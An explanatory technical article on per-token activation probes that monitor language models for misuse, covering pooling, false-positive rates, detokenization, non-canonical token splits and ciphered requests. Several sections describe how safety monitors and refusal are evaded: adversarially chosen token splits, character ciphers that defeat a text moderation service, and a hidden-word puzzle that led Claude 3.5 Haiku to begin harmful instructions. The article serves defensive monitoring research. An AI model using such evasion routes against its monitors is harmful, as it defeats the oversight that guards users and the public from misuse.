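# Concepts Spread Across Many Tokens and the Limits of Per-Token Safety Monitoring

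## What a per-token monitor reads

Companies that run large language models also run monitors, which are automatic systems that check for misuse, such as requests for help with a weapon or a computer break-in. Some monitors are themselves language models that read the conversation as text. Others are far smaller and use only the numbers that the monitored model already computes for each token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one). They convert these numbers into a score for each token and raise an alarm when the scores are high. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the monitors of this kind that Google deployed in its Gemini models.

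Scoring tokens this way is attractive because it takes little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scoring one token takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations on a model with 27 billion parameters. Running even a small separate language model over the same token takes about 8 billion operations.

Harm is seldom confined to one token. Every word of a dangerous request may be ordinary, and a plan can stretch over pages. A monitor that scores tokens one by one can still detect harm that no single token contains, under conditions that depend as much on the monitored model as on the monitor.

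### How a model mixes its text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). At each token, every layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. In large models, the vector can contain tens of thousands of numbers. An activation is the vector at one token and one layer.

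Each layer consists of a small network called a multilayer perceptron, which processes every position separately, and attention, which works across positions through several heads running in parallel. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, each head assigns weights to the current position and the ones before it, gathers information from their residual streams in proportion to those weights, and writes the result into the current token's residual stream. In a standard transformer, therefore, only attention moves information from one token position to another. *Sightline* (2026), a study of data flow in applications built on language models, relies on this property. Among newer designs, hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information along the text, and sliding-window attention layers reach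 back only a limited distance.

In a model that writes from left to right, the activation at token *t* depends only on tokens 1 to *t*. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) relies on this property to reconstruct prompts. In "the bank of the river", the activation at "river" can reflect both nouns, but the activation at "bank" can't reflect "river". The combined meaning of several words can therefore appear only at the last of them or later, so a monitor that doesn't flag the early words of a harmful request may be working correctly.

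A per-token monitor scores tokens one at a time, but attention has already mixed information from earlier text into each activation it reads. Elhage and colleagues prefer the name "residual stream" to the older "embedding" partly because they believe the vector at one token often has room reserved for information about other tokens.

The monitor in *ADTGuard* (2026) assigns a risk score to a reply at every token. In one test, the reply offered a series of euphemistic suggestions for ridiculing someone. The score rose as the suggestions accumulated and first passed 0.5 at token 105, a Markdown delimiter with no meaning of its own. ADTGuard itself may have combined some of the evidence across tokens, so the example shows where an alarm can occur but not whether the monitor or the underlying model combined the evidence.

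### From activations to an alarm

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The simplest is linear:

z_t = w·h_t + b

Here h_t is the activation at token *t*, w contains one weight for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds b to get the logit, z_t. Developers record the model's activations on texts labelled harmful or harmless, then adjust w and b until harmful texts score high and harmless ones low. By the usual convention, which *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) follows, a logit above 0 means "more likely harmful than not". The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts a logit into a probability, so −2 becomes about 12%, 0 becomes 50% and +4 becomes about 98%.

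The designers of a monitor also have to choose which layers of the model it reads. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B after comparing several. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one vector and found that their probe got worse as they removed layers.

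A conversation of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 logits, which the monitor must combine into one decision by pooling. Mean pooling averages all the logits. Maximum pooling keeps only the highest. Sliding-window pooling averages the logits in each run of neighbouring tokens and then takes the highest of those averages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues train with windows of 16 tokens so that a single outlying score doesn't get a whole exchange flagged. With a linear probe, averaging the logits gives the same number as averaging the activations and applying the probe once, so mean pooling discards where in the text anything happened.

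*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) calls a probe stateless if it scores each token from that token's activation alone, and stateful if it also uses information from earlier positions through smoothing, attention or recurrence. A stateless probe keeps no information about earlier tokens itself, but the activation it reads can contain some, because the model uses earlier tokens to compute it.

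### Three conditions

This kind of monitor can detect something spread over many tokens only if the model combines the pieces and represents the result in a form the probe can detect, at a layer the probe reads and a token it scores. Pooling must then preserve the probe's high score.

Each of the following cases is tested for combination, readability and pooling. This test is a synthesis that comes from no single paper, and it is useful because each failure needs a different repair. If pooling lost the signal, developers can change the pooling method and leave the probe alone. If the signal was unreadable, they can try another layer or a more flexible probe. If the model never combined the pieces, no probe that reads one token at a time will find the combination, so the monitor has to combine them itself.

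### Combination: why "A and B" is hard

Machine-learning researchers studied a version of this problem well before they had language models to monitor. In multiple instance learning, a program learns from labels on whole bags of items rather than on individual items. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) surveys the field. The standard assumption is that a bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive, which is also the assumption behind maximum pooling. The survey gives the example of identifying a beach from patches of a photograph. A beach has both sand and water, but deserts also have sand and seas also have water, so no single patch is enough to identify a beach. Another example is a traffic jam, where each car contributes to the classification but none is sufficient by itself.

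The same difficulty in terms of scores: suppose that each token's score depends on that token alone, and that the monitor adds the scores and compares the sum with a threshold τ. It should flag a text that contains A and B, and pass a text that contains A twice or B twice. Flagging the pair requires

s(A) + s(B) > τ.

Passing the repeats requires 2s(A) ≤ τ and 2s(B) ≤ τ. Adding these inequalities and halving the result gives s(A) + s(B) ≤ τ, which contradicts the requirement for the pair. So a monitor of this type that flags the beach must also flag a picture of only sand or one of only water. If A and B have equal scores, "A and B" and "A twice" have the same sum. Averages over texts of equal length lead to the same contradiction. The maximum does worse, because any pair that it flags contains a member that it would flag alone.

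The argument so far assumes that a token's score depends only on that token, but in a transformer it can also depend on earlier tokens. Suppose that attention at B has brought in the information that A came earlier. The activation at "B after A" then differs from the activation at "B after B", and a probe can give +4 to one and −2 to the other. Every pooling rule can use that difference. *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) deliberately applies self-attention among the items before pooling, so that a classifier can handle bags that count as positive only when every required concept is present. Language models already have attention, so the argument about sums matters only where the model has not combined A and B by the layer that the probe reads.

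A linear probe can detect that A and B have both occurred even if the model doesn't represent "A and B" as a concept, as long as it represents both facts at the same token. Suppose one number in the activation at B is 1 if A has occurred so far and 0 otherwise, and another number does the same for B. A probe with weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −1.5 then gives +0.5 when both have occurred and −0.5 when only one has, however many times it has occurred.

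### Readability: present is not the same as legible

In one sense, all of the earlier text reaches a later activation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. The theorem covers standard transformers with smooth components and randomly initialized weights, after any finite number of training steps. In billions of comparisons across six language models, no two prompts gave matching activations. The last token's activation therefore identifies the entire prompt, including any request split up and hidden in it.

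That theorem is of limited help to a monitor because it guarantees only that two activations differ. A probe needs harmful prompts to differ from harmless ones in a consistent way, which the theorem does not guarantee. Even recovering the text is laborious. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm works through the prompt token by token, trying candidates from the vocabulary until one matches, and it needs the activations at every position. They leave efficient recovery from the last activation alone to future work. The readability condition requires more than the presence of information, since otherwise it would always hold and would not need testing.

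A linear probe can use only some of the information in an activation. As *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) recounts, researchers introduced such probes to test whether a feature is linearly separable, meaning that one flat boundary through the space of activations divides the cases with the feature from those without it. In the example above, "both A and B" is linearly separable, but "exactly one of A and B" is not, because no choice of weights and constant for the same two numbers gives a positive logit when A or B is present alone and a negative one when both or neither are. The same paper proposes polynomial probes, which also use products of several neurons' values, and adding a single product term lets a probe detect "exactly one of A and B" from the same activation.

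### Pooling: a worked example

These examples assume that combination and readability work well enough for some tokens to stand out. The alarm threshold is 0, the background logit is −2, and each text has 1,000 tokens, except in the last row of the table. In one harmful text, ten adjacent tokens score +4 (a burst). In a harmless text, a single token scores +4, perhaps because a stray word resembles something dangerous. In another harmful text, 40 tokens spaced 25 apart score −0.5 (a scatter). The last row puts the burst in a text of 10,000 tokens.

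| Text | Mean | Maximum | Best 16-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst, harmful | −1.94 | +4 | +1.75 |
| Stray word, harmless | −1.994 | +4 | −1.625 |
| Scatter, harmful | −1.94 | −0.5 | about −1.91 |
| Burst in 10,000 tokens, harmful | −1.994 | +4 | +1.75 |

The mean stays well below the threshold. For the burst it is (10 × 4 − 990 × 2)/1,000 = −1.94, because the 990 background tokens outweigh the ten that matter. The maximum catches the burst at either length, but it also gives the stray word +4 and so raises a false alarm. The 16-token window handles both correctly. A window containing the whole burst averages (10 × 4 − 6 × 2)/16 = 1.75, while one containing the stray word averages (4 − 15 × 2)/16 = −1.625.

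All three rules miss the scatter. It raises the sum of the logits by 60 over the background, as the burst does, so the two contain equal evidence in that sense and have the same mean. But the scatter's tokens lie farther apart than the window is wide, so each window holds at most one of them. A wider window would not help, because every token in the scatter scores below 0 and any average of those scores is also below 0. To catch the scatter at this threshold, the monitor would have to add up evidence as the text goes on, as a recurrent probe can learn to do, or the model would have to add it up itself and produce a high score at some later token.

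The mean also becomes less useful as the text gets longer. The same harmful burst in 10,000 tokens gives a mean of −1.994, equal to the mean for the harmless stray word in 1,000 tokens.

Experiments confirm that the best rule for combining token scores depends on how the evidence is spread through the text. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect high-stakes conversations. The mean and two kinds of weighted average did best, the maximum and the windowed maximum mostly did worse, and the last token's score consistently did badly. They suggest this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, looked for requests about biological weapons, where the dangerous part may be a small fraction of a long prompt. Their mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest language model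 they trained for the task.

### Why the threshold cannot simply come down

Lowering the threshold on the mean to −1.97 would flag the burst and the scatter in 1,000 tokens, but not the harmless stray word. The margin is tiny, so a harmless text whose ordinary words score −1.9 instead of −2 would also trigger the monitor. No threshold on the maximum or the window would flag the scatter without also flagging the stray word, which scores higher on both.

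The choice of threshold involves a trade-off between two rates. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection.

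In deployment, a monitor's usefulness tends to depend mainly on its false-positive rate, because nearly all traffic is harmless. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues treat the harmful share as negligible when they work out costs. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Out of a million exchanges, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each had one harmless exchange a day, a 1% rate would produce more than ten million false alarms daily.

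Developers who refuse flagged requests outright therefore aim for a rate well below 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first classifiers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, say that even this increase helped keep the system from wider use. Their own system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a month-long trial. Its probe flags far more, about 5.5% of traffic, which is acceptable because those exchanges go to a second classifier that uses more compute, an arrangement called a cascade.

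Scoring every token makes a low false-alarm rate harder to reach. Under maximum pooling, one wrongly flagged token is enough to flag a harmless text. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that a classifier mislabelling 1% of the items in every negative bag is 99% accurate on those items but misclassifies every one of those bags. If errors are independent, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of a false alarm only when the chance at each token is about 1 in 100,000. Neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so real errors cluster and the per-token rate can be somewhat higher, but of the same order of magnitude.

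A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss most cases at low false-positive rates. AUROC is the area under a curve of recall against the false-positive rate, and rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of the curve's width. A monitor that caught nothing in that range could still have an AUROC of 0.99. McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged above 0.91 on conversations unlike those in their training data, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor they tried caught 55%. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, though a probe could serve as the first stage of a cascade.

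A probe with a high AUROC can still have substantial room for improvement. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) started with a probe that had an AUROC of 97.4% and raised recall at 1% false positives by more than a third. They kept the probe linear but changed the training rule so that several windows together had to support a verdict of harm.

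## Words cut into several tokens

A single word is the smallest concept that can spread over several tokens. Tokenizers, the programs that turn text into tokens, have a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries in GPT-2). They keep common words whole and split rarer ones, so "unhappiness" can become "un", "h" and "appiness". No piece means "unhappiness", so the model has to combine all three to represent the word, a process researchers call detokenization.

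*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "detokenization" to 2022, when researchers found neurons (single units of a multilayer perceptron) that responded to "Libertarian" although the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian". Such a neuron can respond to the word only at "arian", once the model has processed both pieces.

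### The word forms at its last token

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether a model's activations distinguish words split into several tokens from nonwords, mostly using Llama2-7B, a model with 32 layers. They collected 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping typical endings at the end. At each layer, they classified the last token's activation as word or nonword by its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and peaked at 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words, accuracy reached only 61%. Those tokens also follow familiar pieces, so familiar combinations alone can't explain the 89%.

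To find out which word the activation represented, the researchers took words that are normally one token and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". The correct answer was then the vector that the model's vocabulary stores for "cats". At layer 15, the original word's vector was the closest in the vocabulary to the last piece's activation in more than 80% of cases. It was the closest in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. When a typo had broken up the word, the rate peaked at about 40%.

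Words that the tokenizer always splits have no stored vector of their own, so Kaplan and colleagues tested them differently. They inserted the last token's activation into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time. It never did so for 22.6% of the words, whichever layer the activation came from. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's internal lexicon may lack these words, although a model might be able to use a word in context without being able to spell it out from one vector. Either way, the failures matter for safety monitoring because tokenizers split many technical terms and names.

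The same experiments showed roughly how the word forms. In the first two or three layers, the last token of a two-token word attends strongly to the first piece, and this attention then drops sharply. The multilayer perceptrons next add vectors that resemble the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues deleted those additions, which occurred in about 5% of layers, recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random additions had little effect.

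The model also uses the result. It answered 88% of questions correctly when asked for the capitals of countries whose names the researchers had split. Deleting the word-like additions cut its accuracy to 41%, while random deletions cut it to 74%.

### Finding the parts responsible

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) located the process more precisely with activation patching. This method runs a model on two inputs and copies one component's output from the first run into the second. If the second result then resembles the first, the copied output carried information that affected the result.

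They first needed a measure of whether reassembly had succeeded. They ran each word once as a single token and once in two pieces, and compared the activations near the end of the network:

canonicity = (h_split · h_whole) / (‖h_split‖ ‖h_whole‖)

Here h_split is the activation at the last piece and h_whole is the activation at the single token. This is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. When "advanced" was cut into "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions for the next token were nearly the same as for the whole word. When it was cut into "advance" and "d", the predictions included "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet". The most likely next token was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time among splits in the top fifth by canonicity, and 24% of the time among those in the bottom fifth.

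Busigin and Pinter then built thousands of pairs, each with one successful and one failed split. In some pairs the last piece was the same: "po" and "or" reassembled well into "poor", while "err" and "or" did badly for "error". Any difference at "or" must have come from the first piece, through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run closed 53% of the gap, moving the final activation about halfway from its original similarity to "poor" to that of a successful split. No other single component had such a large effect at any layer. (They count layers from 0, so layer 1 is the second.)

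Attention also moves information between ordinary words, so the test was repeated on phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, the same intervention closed 6.2% of the gap for phrases and 50.8% for split words.

In other pairs the first piece was the same, as in "folder" and "food", which both began with "fo". Copying the layer 1 attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, because that output was almost identical in the two runs. Copying the output of the layer 1 perceptron closed 53%. Together, the two experiments show that attention brings information about the first piece to the last position, and the perceptron combines it with the last piece.

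Attention contributes little. Three heads account for most of the effect, and the vectors they write point only slightly towards the whole word's own vector, with an average cosine of 0.053. As Busigin and Pinter raised the perceptron's output at the last piece from zero to normal strength, canonicity climbed smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They take this as evidence against an all-or-nothing lookup of stored words, which is one way to read the "internal lexicon" of Kaplan and colleagues. Canonicity was still 0.78 with the output at zero, so layer 1 isn't solely responsible, and removing the perceptron's output at layer 0 did comparable damage.

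### What the weights show about attention

The attention heads must somehow find the right earlier piece. Kamoda and colleagues studied how this happens in the smallest GPT-2 model, using only its weights and running no text through it. In GPT-2, the input at each position is the sum of a vector e for the token and a vector p for its position. Leaving aside scaling and bias terms, a head in the first layer scores an earlier token *j* from the current token *i* as

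(e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j)ᵀ = e_i W e_jᵀ + p_i W p_jᵀ + e_i W p_jᵀ + p_i W e_jᵀ

where W is a matrix that the head learned in training. The first term on the right depends only on which two tokens they are, and the second only on where they stand.

Kamoda and colleagues computed the first term for pairs of tokens across the vocabulary. When the current token was "iens", head 7 gave its two highest scores to " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top scores included "Peter" and "Michael", so the same head also links the parts of names. They checked the scores against word-pair counts from a large web text corpus, and head 7 had an average AUROC of 0.88 for identifying tokens that actually precede the current one. Other heads did much worse, including one that mainly matched a token with earlier copies of itself. The position terms favour nearby tokens, so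 head 7 gives most weight to likely partners a short distance back.

This explains where attention goes in one layer of a small, old model, but not how the pieces become a word or what turns the mechanism off when the current token is already a complete word. In two larger GPT-2 models, Busigin and Pinter found that the last piece's activation after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap, and that most of the reassembly happened several layers later.

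### How many layers reassembly takes

Busigin and Pinter repeated their tests on twelve models and found both stages in all of them. The depth of these stages varied with how the model encodes word order. Rotary encoding builds the distance between two tokens into the attention calculation, and ALiBi, a less common method, lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Learned absolute encoding, used in GPT-2, gives each position its own vector, so the model has to compute distances from pairs of positions. The table gives the first layer at which the last piece's activation closed at least 80% of the gap.

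| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 (BLOOM-7B1) | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

They put the process at 1 to 5 layers for models with rotary positions and 5 to 10 layers for models with learned absolute positions. Model size, training data and tokenizer type did not separate the two groups. They suspect that a rotary head can pick out the preceding token in one step, but they have not tested this. The largest model had 7.1 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to today's leading systems.

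Longer words need more layers because the middle pieces pass information along. In Llama2-7B, a two-piece word reached the 80% mark at layer 2 and a six-piece word at layer 6. To test this, Busigin and Pinter replaced the middle pieces' activations with those from a failed split. Canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words. The middle pieces also partly compensate for one another, since replacing them all together lowered canonicity by more than the separate losses combined.

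These depths are shallower than the layers at which Kaplan and colleagues could read the word, but the two methods measure different things. Patching shows when an activation contains enough information for the remaining layers to finish processing the word. Comparing the activation with vocabulary vectors works only once it represents the word in a recognisable form. A probe needs information in a form it can read, so the earliest layer that passes the patching test may be too early. A middle layer, such as the one Google's Gemini probes read, is a safer choice. In eleven of the twelve models, even four-piece words had passed the 80% mark by halfway through the network.

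### A probe for failed reassembly

Reassembly doesn't always work, and Busigin and Pinter showed that a simple probe can detect failures early. They ranked split words by canonicity, took the top and bottom fifths, and averaged the early-layer activations at the last piece within each group. The difference between the two averages gave the probe's direction:

d = (μ_success − μ_failure) / ‖μ_success − μ_failure‖

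The probe scores a new activation h by its projection on this direction, h·d. On Llama2-7B at layer 2, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A probe built only from isolated words still reached 0.91 on different words in sentences. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in context.

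These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because the test left out the middle 60% of words, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart. The test also covered only words that have a single-token form. Terms that tokenizers always split have no such form to serve as a reference, and Busigin and Pinter leave open whether the same mechanism handles them.

### How well models cope with unusual splits

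Tokenizers normally cut a text the same way every time, and models train almost entirely on those standard splits. The same text can usually be split in a vast number of other ways. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 20 benchmarks, using random splits and then text cut into single characters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) ran similar tests in 27 languages on six tasks. The table shows the share of normal performance each model kept.

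| Study | Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3-8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

Some losses were much larger than the averages. On an easy science quiz, OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 85.4% to 48.4% with random splits. Llama-3.1-8B lost about twice as much in the multilingual tests as in the mainly English ones, although the tasks also differed. Ghosh and Jyothi found greater sensitivity in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Most of the loss remained when they compared only splits with nearly the same number of tokens, so the extra length of the input was not the main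 cause. Larger models did a little better. On multilingual question answering, the loss shrank from 14.6% in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to 10.8% in one with 14 billion.

Unusual splits can help when a task depends on spelling or digits. Zheng and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2% by grouping the digits in threes from the right.

A model can recover an unusually split word without treating it as normal. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B could repeat such a word 92.0% of the time, and the base version 90.8%. But both did little better than guessing when asked which of two words was misspelled, when one was a real misspelling and the other was spelled correctly but split unusually. Similar recognition of the words can also lead to very different behaviour, as the base models tended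 to continue such text with garbled words while the instruction-trained models answered fluently.

Developers can train models to handle unusual token splits. Steger, Li and colleagues found in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) that randomly chosen splits lowered the accuracy of a small Llama model by 29.8% after ordinary training. Fine-tuning on varied splits kept accuracy nearly constant on a set of word puzzles, even when the test text contained many extra splits.

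### What this means for safety filters

A filter that looks for the single token "poor" will miss the same word split into "po" and "or". Splitting doesn't affect a filter that converts the tokens back into text, because the letters are unchanged. The service can also tokenize that text again in the standard way before passing it to the model. This doesn't help with misspellings, because they change the text itself, and the model's own ability to recover the word then matters more.

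Splitting has been used to get harmful requests past safeguards, as Ghosh and Jyothi note.

A probe may have an advantage over a token list because it can read the activation at a word's last token, after the model has combined the pieces. But that activation may still lack the signal the safety probe is meant to detect.

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tested this on OLMo-2-7B. They trained a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts in their standard splits, using the activation at the final token before the model's reply. They call it a refusal probe because earlier work indicates that this activation reflects whether the model will refuse more than whether the request is harmful. The probe detected all of the harmful prompts with standard splits, 60.3% with random splits, and only 31.7% with splits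 chosen to get past the model's safety training.

A second probe sorted the harmful prompts into six topics. The chosen splits reduced its accuracy no more than random splits with the same number of extra tokens, and its accuracy stayed above the 35% expected from always guessing the most common topic. The model evidently still had some information about the prompts' topics, though much of the signal for refusal was gone. When Wolf and colleagues added a refusal direction back into the activations, the model refused again.

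That pattern suggests a failure beyond reassembly. The model recovered enough of the text to keep the topic readable but often didn't connect it with refusal. A probe that detects refusal will miss harmful requests that the model fails to refuse for this reason. A probe trained on the content of requests might do better, although telling six harmful topics apart is a different task from telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

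Wolf and colleagues also restored the signal by changing the model. They trained it on harmful and harmless prompts to respond to unusual splits as it had responded to the standard ones. The original probe, without retraining, then classified the attacked harmful prompts as harmful. The training somewhat reduced the model's accuracy on general benchmarks.

Training on harmless prompts alone did not make the refusal probe more robust, even though it removed about three quarters of the distance between the final-layer activations for unusual and standard splits of harmful prompts. The remaining difference was enough to cause the probe to make errors, so generally improving how a model represents split words may not improve a given safety probe.

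The size of the drop may be specific to this model. OLMo-2-7B was the least robust of the three models Zheng and colleagues tested, and random splits alone made the probe miss about 40% of harmful prompts. The probe also read only one token, in most tests at the last of the model's 32 layers. The results therefore don't show how a probe would perform if it scored every token at a middle layer, or if its training data included unusual splits. They also include only the share of harmful prompts the probe recognised, not its false-positive rate, which would be needed to judge a deployed monitor.

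The success probe could partly address this weakness by marking words that the model has probably failed to reassemble, so that low harm scores on those words would carry less weight. Busigin and Pinter propose using the probe to flag failures before the model finishes its reply, but they did not test it alongside a safety probe.

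## Coded text that the model must decode

Splitting a word into unusual tokens keeps its letters in place, but a code changes the letters or hides them among others, so neither the tokens nor the words of a request show what it is about. Text filters can fail completely on such requests. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested OpenAI's moderation service, a text classifier, on harmful requests in seven codes. The service caught 0.2% of the requests in one code and none in the other six.

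A probe might do better because it reads the model's activations, and a model that can answer a coded request has presumably decoded it.

### Before and after the model learns the code

He and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with five codes that rewrite text character by character. The codes are rare in models' training data, and the original model apparently couldn't read them. For each code, the researchers fine-tuned a version of the model on ordinary conversations rewritten in the code and on examples explaining how it works. They had trained the probes to detect harmful requests about biology from the original model's activations, and they attached them to the fine-tuned versions without retraining them.

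They compared four kinds of probe, including one trained with their own multi-window rule. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four.

| Kind of code | Before the model learned it | After |
|---|---|---|
| Letters become numbers, first code | 61.2–63.2% | 96.5–98.0% |
| Letters become numbers, second code | 57.3–61.7% | 96.5–97.1% |
| Letters change places, first code | 59.3–64.4% | 98.2–98.9% |
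| Letters change places, second code | 61.0–67.2% | 98.7–98.9% |
| Other letters replace them | 57.0–61.7% | 97.8–98.8% |

The best result was 98.94%, above the 98.85% that He and colleagues give in their summary. On plain text, the probe trained with their own rule reached 99.90%.

Only the model changed between the two columns, so the improvement must come from how it processed the text. He and colleagues conclude that when a model can't interpret a code, its activations give the probe almost nothing to use. Once the model can decode the text, its activations represent the meaning much as they do for plain text, and the old probe works again. Before fine-tuning, the scores were a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and were highest for one of the codes that only rearrange letters, perhaps because some scrambled words are still recognisable.

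The remaining gap between coded and plain text is larger than the AUROC scores make it look. On plain text, the probe from He and colleagues would rank a harmless exchange above a harmful one in about one of every 1,000 pairs. On coded text, it would do so roughly 11 to 29 times as often. For coded text, the paper reports only AUROC, not recall at a low false-positive rate.

Foreign languages are an easier test of the same idea, because the model can already read many of them. A probe that He and colleagues trained only on English had an AUROC of 99.66% on exchanges in other languages. Training on a multilingual set of the same size raised this only to 99.74%.

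### A probe that needed examples in code

In the study that tested OpenAI's moderation service, a probe trained on plain text didn't transfer as easily. The researchers built a benchmark called CIFR, for which they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B to answer harmful questions in coded text. They trained a linear probe on the activation at the last input token, at layer 32 of 80. When trained only on plain text, the probe had "limited ability" to detect harm in unfamiliar codes, although the fine-tuned models could answer questions in them. Adding examples from one family of codes improved it dramatically. With several families in the training data, it detected 96.8% to 99.5% of harmful requests in three codes it had not seen.

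The two probes differ in ways that might explain the disagreement. The probes from He and colleagues read every layer and score every token, while the CIFR probe reads one layer at one token. He and colleagues also trained their biology probes on attacks that break up a request or disguise the reply, which may have prepared the probes for strange-looking text. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations.

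The improvement in the CIFR study may also have come from probes flagging anything in code, including codes that were new to them. This shortcut would have scored well because all of the study's coded requests were harmful and all of its harmless requests were in plain text. Adding harmless requests in the same codes would have tested for it. The shortcut can't explain He and colleagues' results, because their probes did little better than guessing on the same codes until the model learned to read them.

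Flagging everything that looks encoded would miss some codes, because they look like ordinary writing. Two of the seven codes hid the harmful message in lines of verse. A separate language model, told to watch for coded messages, caught every request in the other five codes but only 46% and 81% in these two. The probe caught more than 99% in both, although its training data included one of these codes.

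A probe may work even if the model is not very good at a code, because recognising that a request is about something dangerous is probably easier than writing a useful answer to it. The CIFR researchers found that Llama-3.1-8B reasoned too poorly in coded text for this kind of attack to succeed, so they chose the 70-billion-parameter model instead. He et al. got their results on Llama-3.1-8B, with different fine-tuning.

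### A word written before the model had recognised it

In both studies, the model could learn each code from thousands of examples. A prompt can also contain a puzzle that the model has to solve on the spot. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) examines one such case. The prompt hid the word "bomb" among harmless words and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to put it together and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word and began to explain, then refused at the start of its second sentence.

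The researchers traced this behaviour with attribution graphs. They first trained a second network to describe the model's computations in terms of features, units that each respond to a recognisable concept. An attribution graph shows which features were active when the model produced a particular token, and how much each contributed to the other features and to the token.

For comparison, the researchers asked the model for the same instructions directly. Features for "bomb" combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These in turn activated features for dangerous requests, then features for refusal, and the model refused with its first word.

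In the graph for the hidden word, by contrast, several groups of features worked in parallel, each extracting a letter or two from the puzzle and making output tokens with those letters more likely. Together they made "BOMB" the most likely output, but as far as the graph shows, the model never combined their results into the complete word before writing it. The model nearly always got the first three letters right, but it had about a 10% chance of producing something like "BOMH" or "BOMBO". A model that had first formed the concept of a bomb and then spelled it out would be unlikely to make such mistakes.

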